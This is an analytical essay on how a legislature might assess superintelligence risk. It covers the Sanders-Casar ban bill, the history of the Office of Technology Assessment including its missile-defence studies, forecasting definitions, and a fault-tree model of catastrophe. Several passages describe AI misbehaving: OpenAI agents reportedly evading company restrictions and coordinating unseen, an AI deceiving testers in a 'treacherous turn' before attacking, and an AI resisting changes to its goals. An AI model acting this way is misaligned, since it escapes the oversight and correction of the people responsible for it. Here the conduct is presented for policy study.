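# Assessing superintelligence for a legislature when the risks are speculative and the experts disagree

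## What technology assessment is and why superintelligence is a hard case

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects. It informs public decisions, especially those of legislatures, whose members seldom have the training to judge technical claims themselves. The practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly around technologies that existed or soon would. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. It is harder to assess because nobody has built it and experts disagree about whether anyone soon will, but legislators still have to take positions on it.

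### A bill to vote on

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily halt work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that "advanced" covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and that the halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Sanders and Casar's short public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death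 penalty" for companies.

A member of Congress voting on a superintelligence ban needs to know more than whether anyone can build superintelligence and how soon. A member who is certain it is coming could still vote no, believing that a ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. President Trump spoke of AI as a race that same week, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Another member could think superintelligence unlikely and vote yes because the harm would be so great if it came. The vote also depends on whether a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the dangerous systems and exclude the harmless ones, what medical or economic benefits a halt would delay, and whether any government could enforce a ban at home or abroad. Several of these questions are more about law and other countries than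 about computers.

Endorsements are of limited help to a legislator because people who share a worry can favor different remedies. In ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), a researcher at OpenAI supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, also takes the danger seriously, but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". A legislator choosing between them needs someone to lay out what each course would probably do.

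### The offices that do this work

Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The closest American law comes to one is in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, in which Congress asked for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The definition in *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on Congress's behalf, is broader. It includes secondary, indirect and delayed effects on society, the environment and the economy. For example, the car had the direct effect of making travel faster and the delayed effect of spreading suburbs.

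The 1972 act created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Members of Congress wanted it because they depended on interested parties for technical advice. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. The new office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with the director as a non-voting member. Only committee chairs, the board or the director could start a study. For its last decade OTA was capped at 143 staff and used outside contractors heavily, and its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, but it did not tell Congress which policy to choose.

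Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Critics said the office duplicated other agencies' work and favored the Democrats, who had dominated Congress for most of the office's existence. They also said it was too slow, because a report could take 18 months or more. Its defenders replied that the staff provided briefings, testimony and interim papers before the final reports. The complaint about speed has some merit for AI. An office that began an 18-month study of superintelligence in October 2025 would publish it in April 2027, seven months after Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

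Congress never repealed the 1972 act. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out. By then GAO had taken over much of the work. In 2002 it ran a trial assessment of biometric identification at the border, with advice from 35 outside experts. It made the function permanent in 2008, and in 2019 it formed a science and technology team with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, far fewer than OTA had. Some of them offer policymakers a list of options, none of which GAO endorses.

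In *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Office of Technology Assessment described itself as widely imitated, and European parliaments did set up their own offices, with different designs. The French office, founded in 1983, is made up of deputies and senators. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, is best known for short briefings. Since 1990 the German Bundestag has contracted its assessments to a research institute in Karlsruhe. The Danish Board of Technology became known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions.

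The Danish design addresses a persistent criticism of OTA. In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove argued that OTA's work sometimes reinforced the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, even though analysts make value judgments when they choose what to study and how to frame it. With superintelligence, those judgments begin with deciding what the word covers.

### What is uncertain, and in what way

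The bill's sponsors have offered more than one definition of superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. In Stan's account of the later bill text, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the earlier wording might have outlawed a product already on the market.

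Even if everyone settles on one definition, harm from superintelligence is still a speculative risk, meaning a possible harm with no record of past cases and no accepted theory for calculating its likelihood. Insurers can price house fires because they have records of a great many. Nobody has a useful count of large asteroid strikes on cities, but astronomers understand orbits well enough to work out the odds. Assessors of superintelligence have neither past cases to count nor a theory that would let them calculate the odds without them.

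Different kinds of uncertainty call for different treatment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A driver with a broken fuel gauge does not know how much petrol is in the tank, but the amount is fixed and a dipstick would measure it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself. Inspecting a fair die will not reveal the next throw, although anyone can calculate that a six has one chance in six. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how things work, on the probabilities, or on how to value the outcomes. Parents who wonder what a five-year-old should learn for a working life that starts in the 2040s are in roughly this position. They may disagree about what employers will want, and therefore about the odds for any career, and about whether income matters more than contentment.

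Uncertainty about superintelligence is largely epistemic, since more research could reduce it, and it is also deep. When an expert puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, a legislator should therefore read the figure as that person's degree of belief, unlike the one-in-six chance of rolling a given number on a die. A colleague with the same evidence may say 0.1 percent without either of them having made an arithmetic error.

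### Steering early or steering late

Waiting for more research can make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can steer a young technology cheaply because few people have money or habits tied up in it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which way to steer. By the time the effects are clear, industries and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol is an example. American drivers could buy it from 1923, and doctors warned of poisoning almost at once, but a government committee concluded in 1926 that the evidence did not justify a ban. When the evidence became strong, decades later, the country's engines and refineries depended on lead. The United States finished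 removing it from fuel for road vehicles only in 1996.

Supporters of a ban think the late stage would be worse with superintelligence than with petrol, because a system cleverer than its makers might, in Sanders's words to the Associated Press, "act independently of human control". In their view, even a slow and expensive correction might then be impossible. People who doubt that such a system is possible fear a costly halt to useful work over a harm that never arrives. Collingridge's dilemma favours neither side, but it explains why each can accuse the other of recklessness.

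Steering a technology early sometimes works. In a House of Lords exchange on superintelligence in January 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer recalled that the British government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982 to examine the ethics of human embryology, long before many later techniques were possible. Parliament passed a law in 1990 that largely followed her committee's advice. The precedent is encouraging, but Warnock could examine a technique already in use, since the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. The peer asked for a similar commission on superintelligence, and the minister pointed instead to the research of the government's AI Security Institute. She had said at the start of the exchange that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it were still under debate.

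The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, proposes another way around the dilemma, which is to keep the technology at the early stage until it is better understood. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that the work can be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. More than 70,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Because this prohibition is conditional and the Sanders-Casar ban is permanent, a legislator could consistently support the first and oppose the second.

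An assessor could report on the scientific condition, but would first have to decide what share of which experts makes a consensus, since the signatories set no threshold. Public support is a matter for polls and elections, and polls need careful reading. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a national survey for the institute in which 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in the same release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, which would include people with no opinion.

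### Three strains on the method

Superintelligence is hard to assess because there is no system to examine, experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, and much of the evidence belongs to developers, the companies that build the most capable AI.

GAO's assessors usually look at how mature a technology is now, who uses it and for what. In the 2002 border study, they could ask about biometric devices that already existed. For superintelligence, they would have to reason from today's systems to a much stronger one, without an accepted theory of which properties carry over.

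When assessors lack measurements, they turn to experts. This is difficult for superintelligence because estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from a small fraction of one percent to well over half. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backed the bill in a personal capacity, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Averaging his view with a sceptic's would produce an estimate that neither of them holds.

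Bartlett's 1963 complaint applies again to AI because of who owns the evidence. The expertise that worried Congress then was largely in government agencies, and the 1972 act required those agencies to give OTA information on request. It also barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities. In AI, private developers hold the best systems, the training records and many of the test results, and they choose how much to publish. OTA's board could at least have issued a subpoena by majority vote. GAO has no statute specifically for its technology assessments and does them on instructions that Congress attaches to its budget.

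Even so, by late 2026 assessors can test parts of the question. Leading models now work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on computers with little supervision, and some of what they do bears directly on whether humans can control them. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. One message investigators uncovered read "We should obey collective". The episode is good evidence that developers can lose track of their systems, but much weaker evidence that such systems would seek to overthrow anyone. Evaluators can also check current models for traits that the bill treats as precursors of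 superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive people, modify their own functions and help design biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute already tracks capabilities that would test the limits of human control.

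## A precedent: assessing missile defence before it was built

Congress has already had to judge a large technology that existed mainly on paper. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The next year the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to research weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The office held most of the evidence and also argued for going ahead, while physicists and computer scientists disagreed in public about whether such a defence could work. OTA assessed the programme in 1984, 1985 and 1988.

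A long-range missile's engines burned for a few minutes, and then it released about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys. These coasted through space for 20 to 30 minutes before falling through the atmosphere, where the defence might have only 40 seconds to act. Planners most wanted to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, because the flame was easy to see and one hit would stop all of a missile's warheads. This would require weapons in space.

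### The 1984 paper and the dispute over it

In spring 1983 OTA commissioned a background paper on beam weapons from Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who later became Secretary of Defense. Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas of the Foreign Relations Committee asked for the result. Carter had full access to classified information but wrote an unclassified paper, because the physics was well known and the designs were too preliminary for secret details to matter.

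Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, conceded that the concepts were too "vague and tentative" for ordinary engineering analysis. He relied on general properties that would hold whichever beam weapon the Pentagon chose, such as the time available to hit a missile while its engines burned. America's MX missile burned for three minutes, to an altitude of about 200 kilometres. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25 percent less. If the Soviets built such missiles, any weapon aimed at the burning stage would lose two-thirds of its time, and some beams could not reach that far down into the atmosphere.

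He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for public expectations or government policy. He considered a weaker defence separately, because some experts thought protecting some of America's missiles would be worthwhile. He set out the arguments on both sides.

Pressler released the paper on 24 April 1984, the day before a committee hearing. In June the Deputy Secretary of Defense asked OTA to withdraw it. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, gave a hostile account of the affair for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He reported that at least three groups of experts had found serious technical faults in the paper, but he described none of the faults. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: a retired air force general, a former under-secretary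 of defense, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They advised him not to withdraw the paper. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

His complaints about procedure were better founded. Carter had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. The paper cost $29,700, $300 less than the director could spend without approval from his congressional board, and the board never reviewed the text. An army official warned two weeks before publication that the draft contained sensitive material, but OTA did not obtain a formal security clearance. Politicians and commentators mistook one consultant's paper for OTA's official verdict. Gibbons had encouraged this by reading long passages of it aloud at the Senate hearing.

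None of this affects whether Carter was right about how fast a missile can burn, but it gave his opponents something else to talk about. One senator asked the FBI to investigate OTA, and another asked the Senate Ethics Committee to do the same. The FBI declined to act without a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies concerned.

### The full studies of 1985 and 1988

OTA's next study, *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), went through the full procedure. The House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested it, the board approved it, and a panel of 21 people advised on it. The panel included two critics of the programme, former Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and the physicist Richard Garwin, as well as Frederick Seitz, who had co-signed one of the attacks on Carter's paper. Carter was also a member, as were executives from Lockheed,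 Rockwell and Martin Marietta. While the study was under way, Warner estimated that opponents outnumbered sympathisers by about four to one. The panel gave advice and criticism but did not have to endorse the report, so OTA could publish it without first getting McNamara and Seitz to agree.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said it meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. Its most useful step was to ask what the programme was for. OTA went through the official statements and found that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal, although many people thought Reagan had promised a shield over American cities. Officials hoped to make defences cheaper than the missiles needed to get past them, and then negotiate cuts in missiles with Moscow.

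OTA also split the question of feasibility into whether engineers could turn laboratory devices into working weapons and whether those weapons would work against an enemy trying to defeat them. A reader could be hopeful about the first and still doubt the second. The report offered, in its own words, "more questions than answers", which must have disappointed any member of Congress who wanted to know whether missile defence would work. OTA later explained that the programme had been too new and had no specific design to examine.

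Congress then directed OTA, in a spending law for fiscal year 1986, to study whether the defence was feasible and whether it could survive an attack on itself. The accompanying conference report added a request about software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) was the public result. Its advisory panel of 18 included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from the programme office's own computing panel because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. It also included Charles Seitz, who had stayed on that panel and helped write its report. The programme office's chief scientist attended as an observer.

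OTA held two workshops in January 1987. In one, analysts from the CIA, the State Department, the RAND Corporation and the programme office discussed how the Soviets would respond. The other brought together software engineers, some of whom had worked on telephone switching or on Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence. The developers of large systems all agreed that nobody should start writing the software until there was a clear statement of what the system had to do.

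The programme office gave OTA its proposed design, schedule and spending figures, and commented on drafts. OTA printed the office's objections next to its own findings. The office had put $275.9 million into "battle management", the computers and communications that would run the defence. OTA regrouped the projects by the problems it considered most serious and found that about 1 percent of the money went to systems that keep working when parts fail, and another 1 percent to new methods of writing dependable software. OTA also asked repeatedly for studies of space mines, satellites that would follow American ones and blow them up, and reported that it could find no adequate analysis.

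OTA delivered a classified version of the report at the end of August 1987, but the unclassified version came out only in May 1988. Although the programme office had helped to produce a complete text that both sides considered safe to publish, the Defense Department withheld the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures. OTA printed their tables of contents and a summary of their conclusions, and complained that the department's position "stifles rational public debate". Readers could therefore learn what OTA thought about whether the satellites would survive but could not check its reasons. The chapter on software appeared in full.

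### Why OTA expected the software might fail

OTA began with what the software would have to do. A human commander would switch the defence on, but computers would then have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and decide which weapons to fire at which targets, with little or no human help. If one kind of sensor failed, another might make up for it, but no backup could make up for a failure of the program that coordinated them all.

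Supporters and critics both accepted that that program would contain errors, because all large programs do. Software errors differ from worn-out parts. When a light bulb fails, a spare will work, but a program fails when it meets a situation that its programmers misunderstood or did not foresee, and a spare copy will fail in that situation in the same way.

Testing finds some errors but cannot find them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate by panel member John Shore for a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Checking every possible sum at one a second would take about 1.3 billion years.

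Some very large systems are nevertheless dependable, and OTA looked at how they became so. Engineers made the long-distance telephone network dependable over years of use by repairing faults as they turned up. Designers at Bell Laboratories told Congress that new telephone software had about one error per thousand lines when it went into service, even after extensive tests.

Missile defence could not be tried out in real use before it was needed, because it would operate only in a nuclear war and its first use would probably be its last. Engineers would have to test it in simulated battles instead. They normally check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, but they would have no data on a sky full of nuclear explosions or on tricks that the Soviets had kept secret. The Soviets could also force changes to the program by changing their weapons, and each change could introduce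 new errors.

OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in battle. It defined catastrophic failure as performing at 10 percent or less of the expected level, so a defence designed to stop 10,000 warheads would meet the definition if it stopped only 1,000.

OTA also compared the planned defence with Safeguard and the telephone network, which supporters often cited as evidence that engineers could build the software.

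| Mark of a dependable system | Telephone network | Safeguard | Planned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Well-known forerunners | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

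Two rows are unknown because nobody had yet designed the system. OTA could still fill in the other five from what it knew about how large software behaves and the conditions in which this software would have to work. The argument is useful for technologies that do not yet exist because it does not require a forecast of the finished product.

The argument has limits. OTA explained "significant" as "large enough to take seriously", which could mean 5 percent or 60. A real chance of failure also did not settle whether to build the system. OTA pointed out that Soviet planners could not be sure the defence would fail, and that this doubt might be enough to deter an attack.

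### The case for the defence

The programme office had appointed a panel of computer scientists and engineers to study the same problem, and the panel met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) reached a more hopeful conclusion than OTA did later. The panel thought that adequate hardware and software could be available within several years. But it called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem", accepted that the software would contain errors, and said that there could never be a full-scale test short of war. It rejected the contractors' designs it had seen as too complicated to build and impossible to test adequately.

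The panel proposed to fix this by changing the design. The United States had never fired its whole nuclear arsenal as a test either, but it could still estimate how the arsenal would perform, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can apply that rate to the rest. The panel wanted a defence made up of groups of satellites that would mostly fight on their own, so that engineers could test a few groups and draw conclusions about all of them. Some groups would waste shots on the same target, which the panel estimated would reduce performance by about 20 percent.

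The panel and OTA agreed that the system had to be testable, but disagreed over whether a clever design could make it so. OTA replied that nobody had released the analysis behind the 20 percent figure. It added that groups exchanging even a little tracking data would need communications nearly as complicated as groups exchanging a lot. OTA's point about spare copies is also a problem here, because satellites that run the same program share its errors. An unforeseen Soviet tactic could defeat many of them at once, and 16 successes in 20 tests would provide little information about that risk.

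The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published a year after OTA's report, made the panel's case with a newer design. In this design, called Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors would orbit the Earth, each with its own computer and little need for central direction. Private estimates put the whole system at 700,000 lines of code, whereas some critics had expected missile defence to need 100 million. The foundation also pointed to a September 1986 experiment in which a spacecraft tracked and destroyed a rocket. The experiment's million lines of code took six months to write and worked the first time.

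These are fair points against the claim that the program would be too big to write, but they are weaker against the claim that nobody could test it, since the 1986 experiment involved one rocket and no enemy. The Heritage Foundation argued that simulations would be enough, because a program cannot distinguish simulated data from real data. That is true, but OTA worried that the people writing the simulation would not know what to put in it. One of the foundation's comparisons is also doubtful, because it put the software of Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, at about 16 million lines, whereas OTA had given about 2 million instructions.

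The foundation's best argument was that critics held missile defence to a double standard, since America already trusted its survival to nuclear missiles that it had never used in a full-scale attack. OTA had also noted this reliance. The computing panel's reasoning limits the argument, because confidence in the missiles rests on their independence from one another, and a defence deserves the same confidence only if its parts are equally independent. Brilliant Pebbles came closer to that independence than the designs OTA had studied.

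The foundation also pointed out that some reporters had misread OTA's "significant probability" as meaning that the defence would probably fail.

### What Congress did with the findings

It is hard to show that the reports changed any votes. Pressler used Carter's paper at once, telling reporters that there was "little or no hope" of beam weapons ending the nuclear threat. Congress as a whole responded most clearly by ordering the study that became the 1988 report. By then the programme office was planning experiments that would need much more money than Congress had been giving it. Congress had started limiting the programme's funding before the finding about software, so the finding cannot have caused those limits.

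The United States never deployed the system, so nobody found out whether its software would have failed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which removed the threat of the attack that the system was meant to stop. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), which is sympathetic to the programme, credits it with preparing the technology for today's missile defences. The same collection includes a 1993 article in which two former directors of the programme defended what they called a $30 billion investment.

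### What carries over to superintelligence

OTA asked whether anyone could test missile defence software adequately before having to rely on it. An assessor can ask the same about superintelligence without predicting when it will arrive or how it will work. The assessor would have to find out what a convincing test would look like, and whether people could still correct a failure the test missed. If no convincing test is possible, that matters to a legislator whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty.

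The answer may be more favourable for superintelligence than it was for missile defence. AI systems already get the kind of everyday use that made the telephone network dependable, and their makers can repair faults as users find them. This experience would help a good deal if superintelligence were a small step beyond familiar systems. Those who fear it expect a larger step, or a system clever enough to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. A superintelligent system might itself look for whatever the tests had missed, as the Soviets did in OTA's analysis.

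Other parts of OTA's method depended on advantages that an assessor of superintelligence would not have. Missile defence had a stated mission, so OTA could define catastrophic failure as a number of warheads getting through. Superintelligence has no single purpose, so an assessor would have to define failure for each use. Carter could also rely on known physics. A missile needs a certain time to burn, and some beams do not pass through air, whatever engineers invent later. No comparable theory sets limits on what a system cleverer than people could do.

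Missile defence also had a single developer, which was part of the government. Congress controlled its budget and could order a study of it by law. Even so, the Defense Department kept three chapters of OTA's report from the public. AI has several private developers, which compete with one another and can continue without a vote in Congress. OTA also had time to spend more than two years answering the request in the 1986 spending law, because the programme office did not expect a decision on building the system until the early 1990s.

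## Defining the question and splitting it into parts

"Is superintelligence dangerous?" is too vague a question to assess. Before collecting evidence, an assessor has to decide which systems count as superintelligent, what counts as danger, what period to cover, and what laws to assume. The assessor could then ask how likely it is that, if Congress passes no new law, an AI system better than the best professionals at nearly all desk work will cause a million deaths by 2045. People can object to every part of that wording, but experts who give different answers are at least disagreeing about the same thing. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did something similar when it asked what missile defence was for before asking whether it would work.

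### What counts as superintelligence

One verb in a bill can change what it outlaws. The early summary of the Sanders-Casar bill, with its "match or exceed" standard across "a broad range" of tasks, could outlaw software that equals good lawyers and doctors without surpassing them. Such software could be legal under the wording the Associated Press reported, which covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI risk used a different test, whether a system can match or exceed human cognition across "most domains". A system could meet that standard across a broad range of tasks without meeting it in most domains.

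The Sanders-Casar bill has a separate test for whether a system could disempower humanity. The test makes sense in a ban, because the sponsors want to cover dangerous systems regardless of their other capabilities. But it doesn't help estimate how dangerous superintelligence would be, because any system that meets the test is dangerous by definition.

Surveys usually define the technology by the work it can do. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked instead about machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50 percent date was 2116.

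This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Respondents may have considered physical work only if the question mentioned occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. They had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem further off. A legislator who saw only the 2047 date would probably feel more urgency than one who saw only 2116.

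Forecasting sites need definitions that somebody can eventually check. On Metaculus, where volunteers forecast future events, casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long superintelligence would take to follow a "weak" artificial general intelligence. The weak kind must pass a few set tests, including school mathematics and an old Atari game. Metaculus has defined superintelligence as an AI that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. This includes professional sport and cooking, though the AI may design robots to do them. In late October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months, and a separate Metaculus forecast put weak general intelligence in September 2027. Adding the two gives a date around the middle of 2030, although medians do not strictly add.

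The Metaculus definition is more demanding than the survey's, since it requires a machine to equal the best humans at everything, yet the forecast date is 17 years earlier. Definitions therefore do not explain all of the disagreement. The Metaculus forecasters were also different people, answering about two years later. Definitions can also differ when the terms look alike. Participants in a 2025 exercise described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence". The 2023 survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence". Both terms shorten to HLMI, but the 2025 term covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

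Careful wording removes some of this confusion. The forecasting group Sentinel defined superintelligence as AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", and a reader asked for something more concrete, since nobody can check "much better" without a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set thresholds for artificial general intelligence. A system has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Even with the definition settled, the forecast dates covered decades. Assuming that it happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance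 by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

An assessor can choose among definitions by looking at what the legislature has to decide. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products use it; and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A committee considering a ban on building superintelligence needs the first date, while one planning help for displaced workers can watch the labour market. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much warning they thought they had.

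### The fault tree

Once the question is clear, an assessor can split it with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a catastrophe and works backwards through the events that would have to happen first. Engineers join events with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough.

Suppose a cellar floods only if there is a severe storm and the pump fails. The pump fails if the power is out or the motor is jammed. If each of those has a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent. If the chance of a severe storm this year is also 10 percent, the chance of a flood is 0.1 × 0.19, or about 2 percent.

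The method became prominent with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Analysts had few reactor meltdowns to count, but they could study the smaller failures that might lead to one.

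Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, applied a fault tree to AI. In their model, superintelligence causes a global catastrophe only if all six of these things happen:

1. An AI that can improve itself until it becomes superintelligent is possible.
2. Somebody builds one, and it does improve itself.
3. People fail to contain it, and it gains enough power to dominate the world.
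4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It fails to give itself safe goals.
6. No other agent, such as a rival AI, deters it from acting unsafely.

Because catastrophe requires all six conditions, its probability is the six probabilities multiplied together. For convenience, Baum and colleagues assigned a probability of 1 to three conditions, assuming that superintelligence is possible, that it is built and that deterrence is absent. They concentrated on containment and the two sources of safe goals, on which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had disagreed in print.

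On containment, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak so that people don't shut it down, then attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel replied that lies quickly become hard to keep consistent. He expected an AI with bad values to reveal them before it learned to hide them, while people could still reprogram it.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it is to teach an AI human values. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that wants only to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values. Goertzel accepted that values are harder to learn than most concepts, but thought AI was getting good at learning complicated things.

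If people failed to give an AI safe goals, it might still develop some. Bostrom doubted this because an AI with a goal has a reason to stop anyone, including its future self, from changing that goal. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might arrive at the same values, centred on things like joy, growth and choice. He conceded that such abstract values could still permit things people would find abhorrent.

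### Working out the sum

Baum and colleagues, not the two men, chose the probabilities used to represent each man's position. They then weighted each position by how plausible they found it.

| Event | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
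| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For each event, they multiplied each man's number by its weight and added the results:

- Containment fails: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51
- People fail to give it safe goals: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55
- It fails to give itself safe goals: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

Then they multiplied the three answers together:

0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25

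The result is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's numbers alone give 51 percent, and Goertzel's alone give 10 percent. Equal weights give 26 percent, but the choice of weights still matters. The 25 percent result gives Goertzel more weight on two events and Bostrom more on one, so switching to equal weights raises two of the factors and lowers the other, and these changes happen to nearly cancel. Choosing weights is harder with more than two experts.

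Baum and colleagues cautioned that 0.25 was probably too high, because they had no justification for treating three of the events as certain and thought it far from guaranteed that anyone would build a self-improving AI. They added that both men could be wrong, and that allowing for other views could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They had put little effort into the numbers, which were mainly for illustration and could be off by several orders of magnitude.

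They still observed that even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could justify extensive regulation, so Bostrom and Goertzel seemed to agree that the risk was major. That conclusion depends on the events they treated as certain. If there were a 10 percent chance that somebody builds a self-improving AI, Goertzel's total would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The tree is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. Replacing Goertzel's number with Bostrom's on containment alone raises the total from 0.25 to 0.30. The same switch on whether people can give an AI safe goals raises it from 0.18 to 0.42. On these numbers, an assessor with time to study one dispute should study how well people can teach AI their values.

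### Sorting the parts by evidence

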